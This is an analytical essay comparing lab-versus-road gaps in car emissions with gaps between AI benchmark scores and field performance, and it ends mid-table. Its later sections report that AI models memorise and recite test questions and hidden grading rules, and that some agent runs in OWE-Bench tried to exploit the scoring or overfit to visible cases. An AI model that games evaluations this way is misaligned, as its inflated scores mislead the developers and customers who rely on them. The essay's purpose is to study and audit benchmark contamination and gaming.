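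Plug-in hybrids have the largest gap of any cars, and most of it comes from a single assumption in the rules. Electric driving produces no exhaust, so the official calculation is roughly

official emissions = (1 − assumed electric share) × emissions with the engine running

The utility factor is the assumed share of distance driven on electricity. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre with the engine running. If the rules assume that its owner drives 80% of the distance on electricity, its official value is 0.2 × 150, or 30 grams per kilometre. An owner who drives only 30% on electricity emits 0.7 × 150, or 105 grams per kilometre. That is 250% above the official value, a gap that can arise even if the laboratory measured everything perfectly.

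The 150 grams cancel out of the gap, which depends only on the two shares:

gap = (1 − real share) / (1 − assumed share) − 1

When the assumed share is high, the divisor is small, so a slight change in the share has a large effect on the gap. The rules set the utility factor from a curve that rises with a car's electric range. Suppose a manufacturer fits a bigger battery and the assumed share rises from 80% to 85%. If owners still drive 30% on electricity, the gap rises from 250% to 367%. If they use the bigger battery to reach 35%, the gap still rises to 333%, even though field performance has improved, with emissions falling from 105 grams to 97.5.

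In the ICCT's June 2026 report, Díaz and colleagues used data from on-board fuel meters to calculate a gap of 265% for plug-in hybrids registered in 2021, 323% for 2022 and 401% for 2023. The European Commission's figure for 2021 is 252%, but it compares fleet averages, whereas the ICCT averages the gaps of individual cars. The 2023 figure is the least certain, since the data covered only 16% of the plug-in hybrids registered that year, compared with 54% for 2021. The ICCT attributes the gap mainly to an overestimate of the share of driving done on electricity. Plötz and Tal explain in *Regulate reality in vehicle emission policy* that the official procedure assumes short trips and daily charging, while most owners do not charge every day and many drive further.

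Plug-in hybrids also show how a change in the mix of products can raise an average gap. Among cars registered from 2021 to 2023, the average gap was 18% without plug-in hybrids and 47% with them. For Volvo, which sold a particularly large share of plug-in hybrids, the average including them was 163%. If a manufacturer's ordinary cars have a gap of 18% and its plug-in hybrids one of 323%, then doubling the plug-in share from 5% to 10% of sales raises its average gap from 33% to about 49%, even though no individual car's gap has grown.

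Designing a car for such a generous formula is hard to call gaming, because a bigger battery does improve field performance for owners who plug in, even if the official credit is several times too large. It is easier to call it gaming when a manufacturer sells plug-in hybrids to drivers it knows will never charge them, since it gets the lower official value and delivers almost no improvement on the road. Plötz and Tal argue that the gap distorts which cars companies design and supply, which is plausible when the reward is this large. But the regulator wrote the assumption, and the gap would be very large even if every manufacturer acted in good faith.

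The regulator can also remove much of the gap by changing the utility factor, and EU rules provide for an adjustment in 2027. In the example, cutting the assumed share from 80% to 50% would raise the official value to 75 grams and shrink the gap from 250% to 40%, with no change in the cars or drivers.

### Correcting the label

The United States has long treated the difference between cars' laboratory and on-road mileage as an error to correct. In 1984 the EPA decided to reduce the mileage on all new-car labels by the same percentages, 10% for city driving and 22% for highway driving, starting with 1985 models.

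Over the next two decades people drove faster and used more air conditioning, and the labels became too optimistic again. For 2008 models the agency added three tests, one with higher speeds and harder acceleration, one at 35 °C with the air conditioning on, and one at about −7 °C. Manufacturers could also estimate the result from the older tests with a formula. In litres per 100 km, the original formula for city driving was approximately

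label value = 0.77 + 1.18 × laboratory value

A car that used 8.0 litres per 100 km in the laboratory got a label value of 10.2, which is 28% more. A car that used 4.0 got 5.5, or 37% more. This is the ratio effect again, because the constant 0.77 is the same for every car and so adds a larger percentage to a smaller figure. The EPA therefore expected a larger percentage gap for efficient cars, without suspecting their manufacturers of gaming the test.

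The correction worked well on average. Fontaras and colleagues report that road emissions were about 30% above the uncorrected values but close to the corrected ones. The fuel-economy standards still use the uncorrected values, so the labels help buyers but don't change what manufacturers have to achieve. The ICCT (2019) recommended that the EU also adjust its labels to average road consumption.

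A formula like this can go out of date, as the one from 1984 did. It also lowers honest and dishonest manufacturers' figures by the same amount. If the average gap that the regulator corrects for already includes gaming, the formula lowers the honest manufacturers' figures too much.

### The car makers' reply

The European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) offered an innocent explanation in January 2024, after the ICCT reported that the gap between laboratory and road results under the WLTP had grown from 8% for cars from 2018 to 14% for cars from 2022. According to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, a repost of a Euractiv article, ACEA said that the ICCT's data, which came from drivers who log their fuel use on a website, were "not fully representative". It said that only the on-board meters were an official source, and that they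 had not been running long enough to show a trend. It added that everyone had always understood that road consumption depends on traffic, terrain, weather, load and driving behaviour, and that the main purpose of the laboratory test is to let customers compare cars.

The objection to the data has held up in part, because the growth that ACEA questioned now looks less steep. In 2026, Díaz and colleagues analysed the meters and found a gap of 18% for cars from 2021 and 19% for those from 2023, excluding plug-in hybrids. This official source showed a larger gap than the website did, but only a slight rise. The ICCT's updated website figures were also lower than before, at 11% to 12% for the same years, and the gap seemed to stabilise for cars from 2024.

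Its list of road conditions is less convincing, because it explains the size of the gap but not a trend. The gap varies between makes, which weakens the point about comparison because the official figures can then rank cars in the wrong order. From 2021 to 2023 the average gap was about 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault. With those gaps, a Renault rated at 5.0 litres would burn 6.3 on the road and a Toyota rated at 5.3 would burn 5.8, so a buyer who trusted the official figures would pick the car that burns more fuel.

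### A fresh ImageNet test

The best-known case in AI of a gap without gaming involves ImageNet, a benchmark in which a model has to name what is in a photograph. By 2019 researchers had competed on it for most of a decade, using the same test images so often that many suspected overfitting. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new images by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them.

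Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points. The overfitting that people had feared could cause such a drop, but two other results are evidence against it. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and a model that gained one point on the old test gained slightly more than one on the new, so the gap narrowed a little as models improved. If researchers had merely been fitting the old images, the latest and highest-scoring models should have lost the most.

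Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. The drop vanished when they chose only the images whose labels human annotators agreed on most. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later traced most of the drop to a statistical bias in how the replication matched the difficulty of old and new images. Correcting for this bias left about 3.6 of the 11.7 points unexplained.

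A barely noticeable difference in how people pick photographs can produce a gap of more than ten points. This result does not rule out gaming in today's language models, whose training data may contain the test questions. The study also did not measure field performance, because the new images were still a test.

### Uneven ability and uneven use

Real tasks differ from benchmark tasks by much more than two sets of photographs do. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, an economic model of how organisations choose AI systems, starts from the fact that a system may be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks similar. A benchmark gives each kind of task a certain weight, and every organisation has weights of its own. In its simplest form, the difference is

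loss in use − loss on the benchmark = sum over tasks of (share in use − share in benchmark) × error rate

A system might get 5% of summaries, 10% of translations and 30% of contract analyses wrong. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would report an error rate of 15%. A marketing agency whose work is 60% summaries, 20% translations and 20% contracts would see an error rate of 11%, while a law firm with 20% summaries, 20% translations and 60% contracts would see 21%. The error rate in use exceeds the benchmark's exactly when an organisation mostly uses the system for the tasks it handles worst. Gans therefore recommends that providers report results by type of task, so that each customer can apply its own weights.

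In an earlier version, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans describes why users might run into weak spots more often than an average suggests. The system's knowledge is like the pillars of a bridge. Between pillars the system has to guess, and its guesses are worst in the middle of a long span. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, their average length is 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres. A benchmark that weights all spans equally will therefore make the system look more reliable than users find it.

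This explains why there might be a gap from the first day, but not why it would grow. Doubling the number of pillars would give spans of 1 and 4 metres, with an engineer's average of 2.5 metres and a walker's average of 3.4. The ratio stays at 1.36, but the difference halves from 1.8 metres to 0.9. On Gans's account, a gap that widens in absolute terms therefore needs another cause, such as users moving towards the weak spots or a system that improves mostly elsewhere.

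### Progress that favours the test

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how uneven progress can matter. The paper places every test question on a scale from 0 (easy) to 1 (hard). A model's score is its average success at those difficulties, so it depends on how hard the questions are as well as how good the model is.

Here is an example with only two levels of difficulty. Easy tasks make up 80% of the benchmark but only 20% of real use.

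| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on easy tasks | 50% | 90% |
| Success on hard tasks | 20% | 30% |
| Official score | 44% | 78% |
| Field success | 26% | 42% |
| Gap in percentage points | 18 | 36 |

The gap has doubled, although the test and what people use the model for have stayed the same. The model improved at both kinds of task, but it improved more at the kind that makes up most of the benchmark, much as cars improved most at the kind of driving in the NEDC. The reply that a confounder must be changing is still correct in a sense, but here the change is in the product itself.

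Sun and colleagues prove that such distortions can make the benchmark misstate the improvement from one model to the next by at most L × W. L measures how sharply the improvement varies with difficulty, and W is the average distance one would have to move the benchmark's questions along the difficulty scale to match real use. In the example, the improvement is 40 points on easy tasks and 10 on hard ones, so L is 30. One would have to move 60% of the questions from 0 to 1, so W is 0.6. The limit is therefore 18 points, which is the amount by which the gap grew.

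They also used the results of many models to estimate the difficulty of the questions in 25 popular benchmarks. In 10 of them, W was at least 0.10 when measured against an even spread of difficulty. An even spread is a neutral default when the real mix is unknown, so this shows that many benchmarks are lopsided but doesn't establish that they are far from actual work.

Some benchmarks differ from everyday use on purpose, most clearly sets of red-team prompts, which try to provoke a model into harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compared two widely used sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real people had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more similar to each other than to the real queries, both on a measure of wording (0.18 versus 0.057) and on one of meaning (0.19 versus 0.055).

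A model could therefore become much better at refusing red-team prompts without ordinary users noticing any difference, and without anyone gaming the evaluation. Kaur points out that the comparison covers only ordinary traffic. The red-team prompts may well resemble real attacks, as their designers intended, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

### Better models and harder work

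People may also give better models harder tasks. Someone with a weak coding assistant might use it for small, routine functions, then give a better one the difficult bugs they used to fix themselves. This would be a confounder that changes with every release and always widens the gap.

Suppose 80% of users' tasks are easy and 20% are hard, and that the benchmark has the same mix. The old model solves 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, so it scores 78% both on the benchmark and in use. The new model solves 95% and 45%, which raises its benchmark score to 85%. Encouraged by this, users give it as many hard tasks as easy ones, and its success rate in use falls to 70%. The gap has grown from zero to 15 points, although the new model is better at both easy and hard tasks.

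The idea that users give better models harder tasks is plausible, and the rebound effect, in which people drive more when their cars use less fuel, is a weak parallel. But this explanation is easy to invoke after the fact. Applying it to a particular gap would require usage records showing that tasks became harder over the same period, and by enough to account for the gap. Without such records, a customer who saw the success rate drop from 78% to 70% would reasonably conclude that the new model was worse and that someone had inflated its score.

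## The view that tests should be audited directly

Records of how people use a product arrive late and are hard to interpret. The ICCT's figures for cars registered in 2023 did not come out until mid-2026, and METR's reviews by software maintainers left the trend uncertain. AI companies often replace a model within months, so by the time the field data are good enough to support an accusation of gaming, customers may already be using its successor.

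Some researchers therefore prefer to examine the test itself, or to give the model a second test that its developer could not prepare for. They can do either as soon as a model comes out. Neither method involves customers, so careless use or a change in what people use the model for cannot explain the result.

### Retesting cars

Car regulators already work this way. A technician attaches portable instruments to the exhaust pipe and measures emissions while the car drives through town and on country roads and a motorway. The EU has required these on-road tests for new models since September 2017, with limits on nitrogen oxides and particles but not on CO2. Similar on-road measurements exposed Volkswagen's diesel software.

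For fuel consumption, a more useful check is to repeat the manufacturer's own test on a production car, as independent laboratories did with the coast-down test. The customer's driving doesn't affect this comparison, so a large difference from the manufacturer's result points to how it prepared or tested the original car. Since September 2020, the European Commission has also been able to test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

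AI auditors look for comparisons that ideally keep the model and the type of task the same and change only whether the developer could have seen the questions.

### Fresh copies of an old test

The best-known attempt is GSM1k (2024), a private set of new school arithmetic problems written in the style of GSM8K, a popular public benchmark. *NitiBench+* (2026), a paper on a Thai legal benchmark, reports that several families of models did up to 13% worse on the private problems. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, apparently describes the same experiment and puts the largest difference at 10%, for models that included Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini and Google's Gemma 7B. The method is still in use, although those models are long out of date.

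*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls such a private copy the strongest control for exposure, though an expensive one. The calculation is simple:

inflation = score on the public test − score on the matched private test

In reported results for 20 models, scores on the public test were as much as 16 percentage points higher than scores on new questions meant to match it. This comparison depends on the two sets being equally hard. If the new questions are harder, a model will score lower on them even if its developers did not game the public test. The ImageNet replication showed that a barely noticeable difference in how people choose the questions can lower scores by more than ten points.

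One way round this is to write all the questions together and publish only some of them. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of how well models use software tools, has 500 public tasks and 500 private ones. Models scored between 0.8 points lower and 9.6 points higher on the public half than on the private half. With halves of this size and scores around 60%, the gap has a standard error of about three points, so a gap of four or five points is weak evidence of a real difference.

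However, every model takes the same two halves, so if the public half is a little easier, it should be easier for all of them. The differences between developers are therefore more interesting than the gaps themselves. The gap averaged 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models. *MCP-Atlas* treats this pattern as a reason to investigate, not as evidence of contamination, because there are few models and the groups differ in size.

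The same check has found nothing elsewhere. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks combine several kinds of thinking, compared 47 model configurations on its public and private questions. The two sets of results correlated at about 0.97, and no model stood out as better on the public questions. This null result is useful because a check that flagged every benchmark could not show which ones had a problem.

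*NitiBench+* has a public set of questions, a private test of 500, and another 672 in reserve in case the private test leaks. For the first 13 models, scores on the public and private sets differed by at most 0.16 points. This gives later auditors an early baseline, which most AI benchmarks lack.

Comparing scores on the public and private halves of a benchmark can reveal that a model has seen the public questions, but not that it has trained on similar ones. A developer can build thousands of practice tasks that resemble the benchmark, as Karpathy describes. Training on them raises both scores equally, so there is no gap between them to detect.

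### Disguising old questions

Good software problems are expensive to write, so some researchers alter existing ones. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the problems in SWE-bench Verified by rewording the bug reports, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting the part near the bug. A component called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. The program had to behave exactly as before, with the bug still in it, and they ran the benchmark's own tests to confirm this.

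Four models lost between 6.0 and 14.4 percentage points on the disguised problems, and the renaming alone lowered scores more than any other single change. To check whether the disguise simply makes code harder to read, Chen and colleagues applied it to problems newer than the models, taken from another benchmark, SWE-rebench. The models needed more steps to navigate the code but solved as many problems as before. The disguise therefore seems to lower scores only when models can remember the original problems.

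It is less clear what the models remember. SWE-rebench covers many more projects than the 12 in SWE-bench, so models may do worse on it because they know its projects less well than a famous one such as Django, rather than because they haven't memorized the particular answers. Programmers who work on Django benefit from the models' familiarity with it, but a company whose code is private does not and would be right to discount the SWE-bench score.

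A stricter version of the test changes the task itself. MaxxBench takes 89 problems from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and alters the requirements or the starting code, for example by specifying lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% on the original problems to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of this drop may not reflect gaming, since an altered task can also be harder.

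### Probing for memorised answers

An auditor can also try to get a model to recite the test. For its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the full details of each problem and had it question another model for up to 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what that model remembered. A separate model judged how much of each answer was information the questions had not given away. With this method, OpenAI got all three companies' models to reproduce details of the problems and fixes.

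Chen and colleagues used human experts instead. They revealed each problem description to the model piece by piece and checked whether its answers contained details it had not yet received. For every model they examined, they found clear signs of leakage on more than 65% of the problems. On more than 18%, the model could recall actual lines of the fix or details of the tests.

Base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, sometimes recite test questions without being asked. Qin and colleagues gave four of them a few solved examples and one test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with the next questions in the test, in order and with the correct answers. In one programming problem it reproduced the original misspelling "examble". It recited both the complete question and its answer for 96% of the problems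 in the programming benchmark HumanEval and 80% of those in GSM8K.

The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks and counted every recited question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with recited questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

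The correction drops ERNIE from first place to last, but it is too severe, because a model may be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. In Qin and colleagues' figures for GSM8K, ERNIE's score fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but it could still earn points on only about 20% of the questions, so it must have answered about 86% of those correctly. It got about 92% of the questions it recited. If the remaining questions were new to it, memorisation added only about five points to its GSM8K score, rather than the 74 points the correction removed.

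Nobody knows whether the questions ERNIE didn't recite were new to it. A probe detects only what a model reproduces, so ERNIE may have seen the whole test even though it recited only most of it. Reciting a test is strong evidence of contamination but a poor measure of how much the contamination raised the score.

Comparing a model with its predecessor also helps. Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a computer's command line, grades models by rules they are not supposed to know. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and does not mention vocal ranges. When Qin and colleagues asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. A musician might guess these ranges, but the model listed hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for the older Kimi K3. Guesswork might explain the older model's 6 but is unlikely to explain the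 newer one's 34, although an automatic judge did the counting.

An audit can use new questions as a control. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test in which three leading models had to guess the text of a hidden answer option in multiple-choice questions. The models succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new options, perhaps because the options followed a pattern, so a correct guess on an old benchmark doesn't prove that the model has seen that benchmark.

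### Reading the questions

Some flaws become obvious only when a person reads the test. OpenAI selected the 138 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

Most of these tests were too strict. One accepted only fixes that contained a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. Another problem came from a change that had repaired three bugs. Its description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three, so a model that fixed only the bug described would fail.

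The 82 flawed problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved only the others would score 83.6%, so the best score at the time, 80.9%, was already close to that limit. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` setting, which the description did not specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1.

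Broken tests lower a benchmark score and contamination raises it, so the two errors can cancel out. Suppose that 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have broken tests, and that a model can solve 80% of sound tasks. Without contamination, the model would fail the broken tasks and score 64%. If it has memorised the expected answers to 16 of them, it scores 80%, the same as its success rate on sound tasks. Someone comparing this score with field performance would see no gap, and so would have no reason to suspect either error.

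Conversely, repairing a benchmark can widen the performance gap. If the benchmark's owners fix the 20 tasks, an honest model's score rises from 64% to 80% while its users notice no change, so the gap grows by 16 points.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which seemed less contaminated. It then audited that benchmark too, and Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that the recommendation lasted five months. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, found 249. From these counts, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

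This time some tests were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Lenient tests raise the score without contamination, so they could explain some of the surprisingly high results, but probably not all. By the engineers' count, 65.9% of the tasks were sound. A model that solved all of those and also passed every lenient test would score 75.3%, but the best model reached 80.3%. The other five points could come from memorised answers or lucky guesses at unstated requirements. The engineers may also have wrongly called some tasks broken.

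The errors an audit finds depend on which results the auditors examine. In SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined problems that a model tended to fail, which helps find overly strict tests but is likely to miss lenient ones. METR's maintainers reviewed fixes that had passed the tests and found many they would not accept.

It also matters who does the auditing. OpenAI sells coding models and was examining a benchmark on which it competes. It did report contamination in its own models, but Ganhotra notes that it did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so other researchers can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores. He wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail that lists the faults reviewers found, the hidden requirements and the checks for leakage, along with a second score on any cleaner subset. He would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks,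 which outsiders currently can't check.

By November 2026, SWE-Bench Pro had a revised public version. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives separate results for the original tasks and for 51 hard tasks from the revision. Such repairs are welcome, but they make trends harder to follow because scores from before and after a revision are not comparable.

### Visible and hidden cases

Another kind of audit measures how closely a model fits the examples it can see. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database. The model has several hours to improve its work and some visible cases to test it on. A separate program then scores the finished work on hidden cases. For 21 of the tasks, the researchers also scored the visible cases by the same rule.

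Every model did better on the cases it could see, by 18 points on average. A benchmark that used only the visible cases would give the three strongest models 64 points instead of 48. (Zero is the starting solution, and 100 is an estimate of the best attainable result.)

The difference averaged 10.6 points on tasks where the visible and hidden cases came from the same source, and 23.8 on tasks where the researchers had deliberately made the hidden cases different. Cheating explains almost none of this difference. Reviewers checked all 2,912 runs and found attempts to exploit the scoring in 38. Eight of those attempts had earned points, and the researchers set those scores to zero. The usual cause was overfitting. For example, one model had to speed up MicroPython, a compact version of Python, and made the practice programs faster instead of the language itself.

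Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 35 points higher on visible cases than on hidden ones, about twice the median gap for the other 13 models. Judged on visible cases alone, it would rise from eighth place to fifth. In two tasks that involved reconstructing machine parts, it came first on the visible parts but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones. All the models faced the same tasks, so a general difference in difficulty between visible and hidden cases can't explain why its gap was so much larger. The European car data didn't allow this kind of comparison, because the gap there grew at all the large brands together.

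Even so, the excess does not show that Google gamed anything, because the model first saw these cases during the test and fitted its work to them within a few hours. Cole and colleagues suggest that training which rewards a model for passing visible tests might produce this habit, but they have not tested the idea. Their term for the difference, "deployment gap", slightly overstates the finding, since the hidden cases are still part of a benchmark and no customer has used the results.

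### Reported and unreported benchmarks

If developers game the benchmarks they advertise, their models should do worse on benchmarks that no developer reports. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tested this across the industry in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The researchers came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and Google DeepMind paid for the work.

Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so raw scores are not comparable. The researchers put models and benchmarks on one scale with the formula

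score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and α sets how steeply the score rises with capability on that benchmark. When C equals D, the model scores 50%. If α is 2 and C is one unit above D, the model scores 88%. On this scale, GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5.

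To test for gaming, the researchers counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had ever published a result on it. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later so that the optimized-for group and the rest would be about equally difficult, which left nine benchmarks in the first group and ten in the second. The researchers then estimated every model's capability twice, once from each group. The scale has no natural zero, so one benchmark had to appear in both groups to align the two sets of estimates, and the researchers repeated the calculation with different benchmarks in this role.

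Models looked 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, which the paper describes as a sixth of a year of progress. At the paper's main estimate of 0.55 units a year, the difference is closer to 0.2 years, or about two and a half months. A sixth of a year fits the faster pace of 0.689 units a year that the paper finds after April 2024.

Ho and colleagues tested whether so small a difference could be chance. For each choice of common benchmark, they shuffled the benchmarks into two random groups 100 times and calculated the difference each time. The share of random divisions that produced a difference at least as large as the real one (the p-value) ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, with an average of 0.22. They conclude that they have no statistically significant evidence of gaming.

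This is weak reassurance, because the test could easily have missed gaming. With only 19 benchmarks, random groups differ a good deal. If their differences roughly follow a normal distribution, a p-value of 0.22 implies that the observed difference would have needed to be about 0.2 to 0.26 units, or four to six months of progress, to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the industry had inflated its advertised scores by three months' worth of progress, the test would probably have missed it.

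The design also averages over all developers, so one company's gaming could be hidden by the others' honest results. The division into groups is also rough, because a developer can train for a benchmark without publishing the result, and it may publish a result because its model is good at that kind of task. The paper finds that Anthropic's models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a visual benchmark, which could simply be specialisation. Still, the result is some evidence against the more extreme accusations. If advertised scores had been a year or more ahead of real ability across the industry, and the unreported benchmarks had been free of the same inflation, the test should have detected it.

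### Rankings instead of scores

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, would rather change what people conclude from a benchmark. He accepts most of the usual criticisms, including gaming, and calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers put the test questions on the internet, where anyone could reuse them, and according to statistical theory this should have ruined the tests. But the rankings held up for image recognition. When researchers trained the main models of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately different collection of noisy web images, the models ranked in the same order.

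The scores did not replicate, even between similar datasets, so on Hardt's account a drop from one test to another is normal and not very informative. A change in the models' ranking, such as ERNIE's fall from first to last or Argon's different ranks on visible and hidden cases, is more informative.

Language models have made rankings less reliable too, because nobody outside the developer knows what data a model was trained on. Hardt compares the models to students who have prepared for an exam to different degrees. He proposes giving every model the same additional training on the task before testing it. Suppose model A scores 70% and model B 65%, but after this training A scores 72% and B scores 78%. A led at first because it was better prepared, even though B learns the task better.

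Giving every model the same practice before testing works even when a developer has built practice tasks instead of copying questions, a case where private test sets fail. But auditors need permission to train the model, which companies do not always give, and the retrained model is no longer the one that customers use. Equal practice also would not erase answers that one model had memorised word for word.

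Hardt also warns that rankings based on many tasks at once are fragile. Adding a few weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the leaders. An auditor who relies on changes in rank therefore has to check that the averaging method did not cause them.

### A clean test of the wrong thing

The main objection to audits is that a test can pass every check and still predict field performance poorly. An inspector who checked only the instruments and the test car would have found nothing wrong with a plug-in hybrid's official value, because the mistake was in the utility factor, the assumed share of driving done on electric power.

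*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, treats contamination and validity as separate problems. Its eight recommendations include preparing for contamination, choosing tasks that represent the ability being tested, and justifying *construct validity*, the claim that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. A secret, carefully checked set of medical exam questions could guard against contamination and still be unlike anything patients ask.

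Supporters of audits can reply that whether a developer gamed a benchmark is a different question from whether its model works in the field. A regulator deciding whether to punish a company needs to know what the company did, and leaked test questions are much better evidence of gaming than a gap between benchmark scores and field performance. If a model fails with a hospital's patients, it makes little difference to the hospital whether the developer gamed the benchmark or the benchmark was irrelevant.

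Auditors also need a reason to pick one test out of hundreds. OpenAI looked into SWE-bench Verified after progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If a benchmark's scores kept climbing because its questions had leaked, auditors would see no such slowdown. People using the new models might be the first to notice that they were no better than the old ones.

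## Can field performance be measured well enough?

Users' complaints are evidence of a growing gap only if somebody records field performance the same way for years. Even for cars, whose fuel use should be easy to measure in litres and kilometres, the available records give different sizes for the gap, and its rate of growth for the newest cars depends on how one calculates the average.

There are four main kinds of record, and each leaves out some drivers.

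| Source | Who records | Who is missing | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers' logs | Volunteers, mostly private owners | Most company cars | Too small |
| Company fuel cards | Drivers whose employers pay for fuel | Most private owners | Too large |
| Magazine tests | Professional testers | Ordinary drivers and most models | Level unclear, trend steadier |
| On-board fuel meters | The car itself | Cars nobody has read yet, owners who refuse | Small for older cars, uncertain for new ones |

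For the ICCT's June 2026 report, Díaz and colleagues obtained drivers' logs for about 1,014,100 vehicles from Spritmonitor.de. They kept about 302,000 vehicles after removing records such as those for vans, those for cars with less than 1,500 km logged, and those with implausible entries. The official emissions of these cars were 7 to 10 grams per kilometre below the German average, probably because private owners tend to buy smaller cars than companies do.

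Fuel-card data have the opposite bias because they come from company cars, which had a gap about eight percentage points larger than private cars in the ICCT's older data.

Magazine testers can keep the driving the same from one vehicle to the next. Until 2022 the magazine Lastauto Omnibus tested popular trucks on one track with a set speed profile and load, and the ICCT has compared the magazine's results with the trucks' certified fuel consumption. Such tests can't measure how much fuel the average driver uses, but they are useful for comparing an old model with its successor.

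On-board meters do not depend on volunteers or testers. According to the European Environment Agency's *Real-world emissions from cars and vans*, manufacturers collect the readings wirelessly or when a dealer services the car. Since 2023, inspectors have also read the meters at periodic roadworthiness tests. The agency uses each car's identification number to match the reading to the official value.

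### From 12.5 million records to 7.8 million cars

Díaz and colleagues started with 12.5 million meter records and used 7.8 million. The table shows what they removed, in thousands of records.

| | 2021 cars | 2022 cars | 2023 cars | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | 6,138 | 4,215 | 2,121 | 12,473 |
| Incomplete, invalid or under 500 km | −442 | −847 | −928 | −2,217 |
| Inconsistent hybrid data | −30 | −3 | −0.2 | −33 |
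| Implausible emissions | −16 | −10 | −2 | −27 |
| Older readings of the same car | −1,797 | −580 | −1 | −2,378 |
| Remaining | 3,853 | 2,775 | 1,189 | 7,818 |

The largest cut is harmless because it removed no cars. Many cars had readings from more than one year, and the researchers kept only the latest.

The filter for incomplete records is more worrying, because it removed 7% of the records for 2021 cars but 44% of those for 2023 cars. Some of the newer cars may not have driven 500 km yet. But if some manufacturers send in more incomplete records than others, the filter also changes the mix of cars, especially for 2023, the most important year for spotting a new trend.

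The filter for implausible emissions removed only 0.2% of the records. It dropped combustion cars whose recorded emissions were more than three times their official value or at least 30 grams per kilometre below it. Most of these records are probably faulty, but anyone looking for gaming should examine them before discarding them, because a very large gap could be a sign of it.

### The newest cars are the least certain

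Excluding zero-emission cars, the filtered sample contained about 42% of cars registered in 2021, 33% of those registered in 2022 and 13% of those registered in 2023. Coverage is higher for older cars because they have had more chances to visit a workshop. Dornoff and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it takes about three years to collect comprehensive data on the cars registered in a given year.

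The cars that report early are not a random selection. Díaz and colleagues point out that expensive models are more likely to send data wirelessly. Cars that cover long distances may also reach the workshop sooner, and if they spend more time on motorways, their gap will be larger than average.

Weighting can correct part of the bias from uneven reporting. Suppose a model with a gap of 16% makes up 80% of registrations and one with a gap of 32% makes up the other 20%. The true average is 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 32, or 19.2%. If more frequent reporting raises the second model's share of the sample to 40%, the simple average is 22.4%. Weighting each model by its share of registrations restores the average to 19.2%.

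The choice had a similar effect in the real data, which here exclude plug-in hybrids.

| Average gap | 2021 cars | 2022 cars | 2023 cars |
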